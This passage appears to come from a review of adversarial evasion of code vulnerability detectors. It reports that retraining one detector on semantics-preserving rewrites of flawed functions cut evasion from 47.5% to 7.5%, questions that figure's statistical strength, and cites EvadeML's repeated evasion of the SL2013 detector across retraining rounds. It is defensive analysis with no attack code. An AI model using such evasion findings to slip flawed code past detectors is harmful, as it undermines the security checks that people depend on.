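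They then retrained the third detector on rewritten code. They took 400 flawed functions that it had caught, generated 24,835 rewrites from 360 of them, and kept the other 40 for testing. Before retraining, rewrites of 47.5% of the test functions evaded the detector. Adding 85% of the generated rewrites to the training set nearly doubled its size and cut the rate to 7.5%.

A miss rate of 7.5% on 40 test functions is three misses, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 20%. The true rate may be higher than 7.5% because 85% was the best of several proportions tried on the same 40 functions.

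Rath and colleagues tested the retrained detector on rewrites produced by the same fixed rules as the training examples, without using the detector's answers to guide the changes. They do not report an attack adapted to the retrained detector. Tong and colleagues' experiment with the SL2013 detector shows that a new attack can still succeed after retraining. EvadeML kept finding many new ways past SL2013 during the early rounds of retraining and began to fail only after six rounds.
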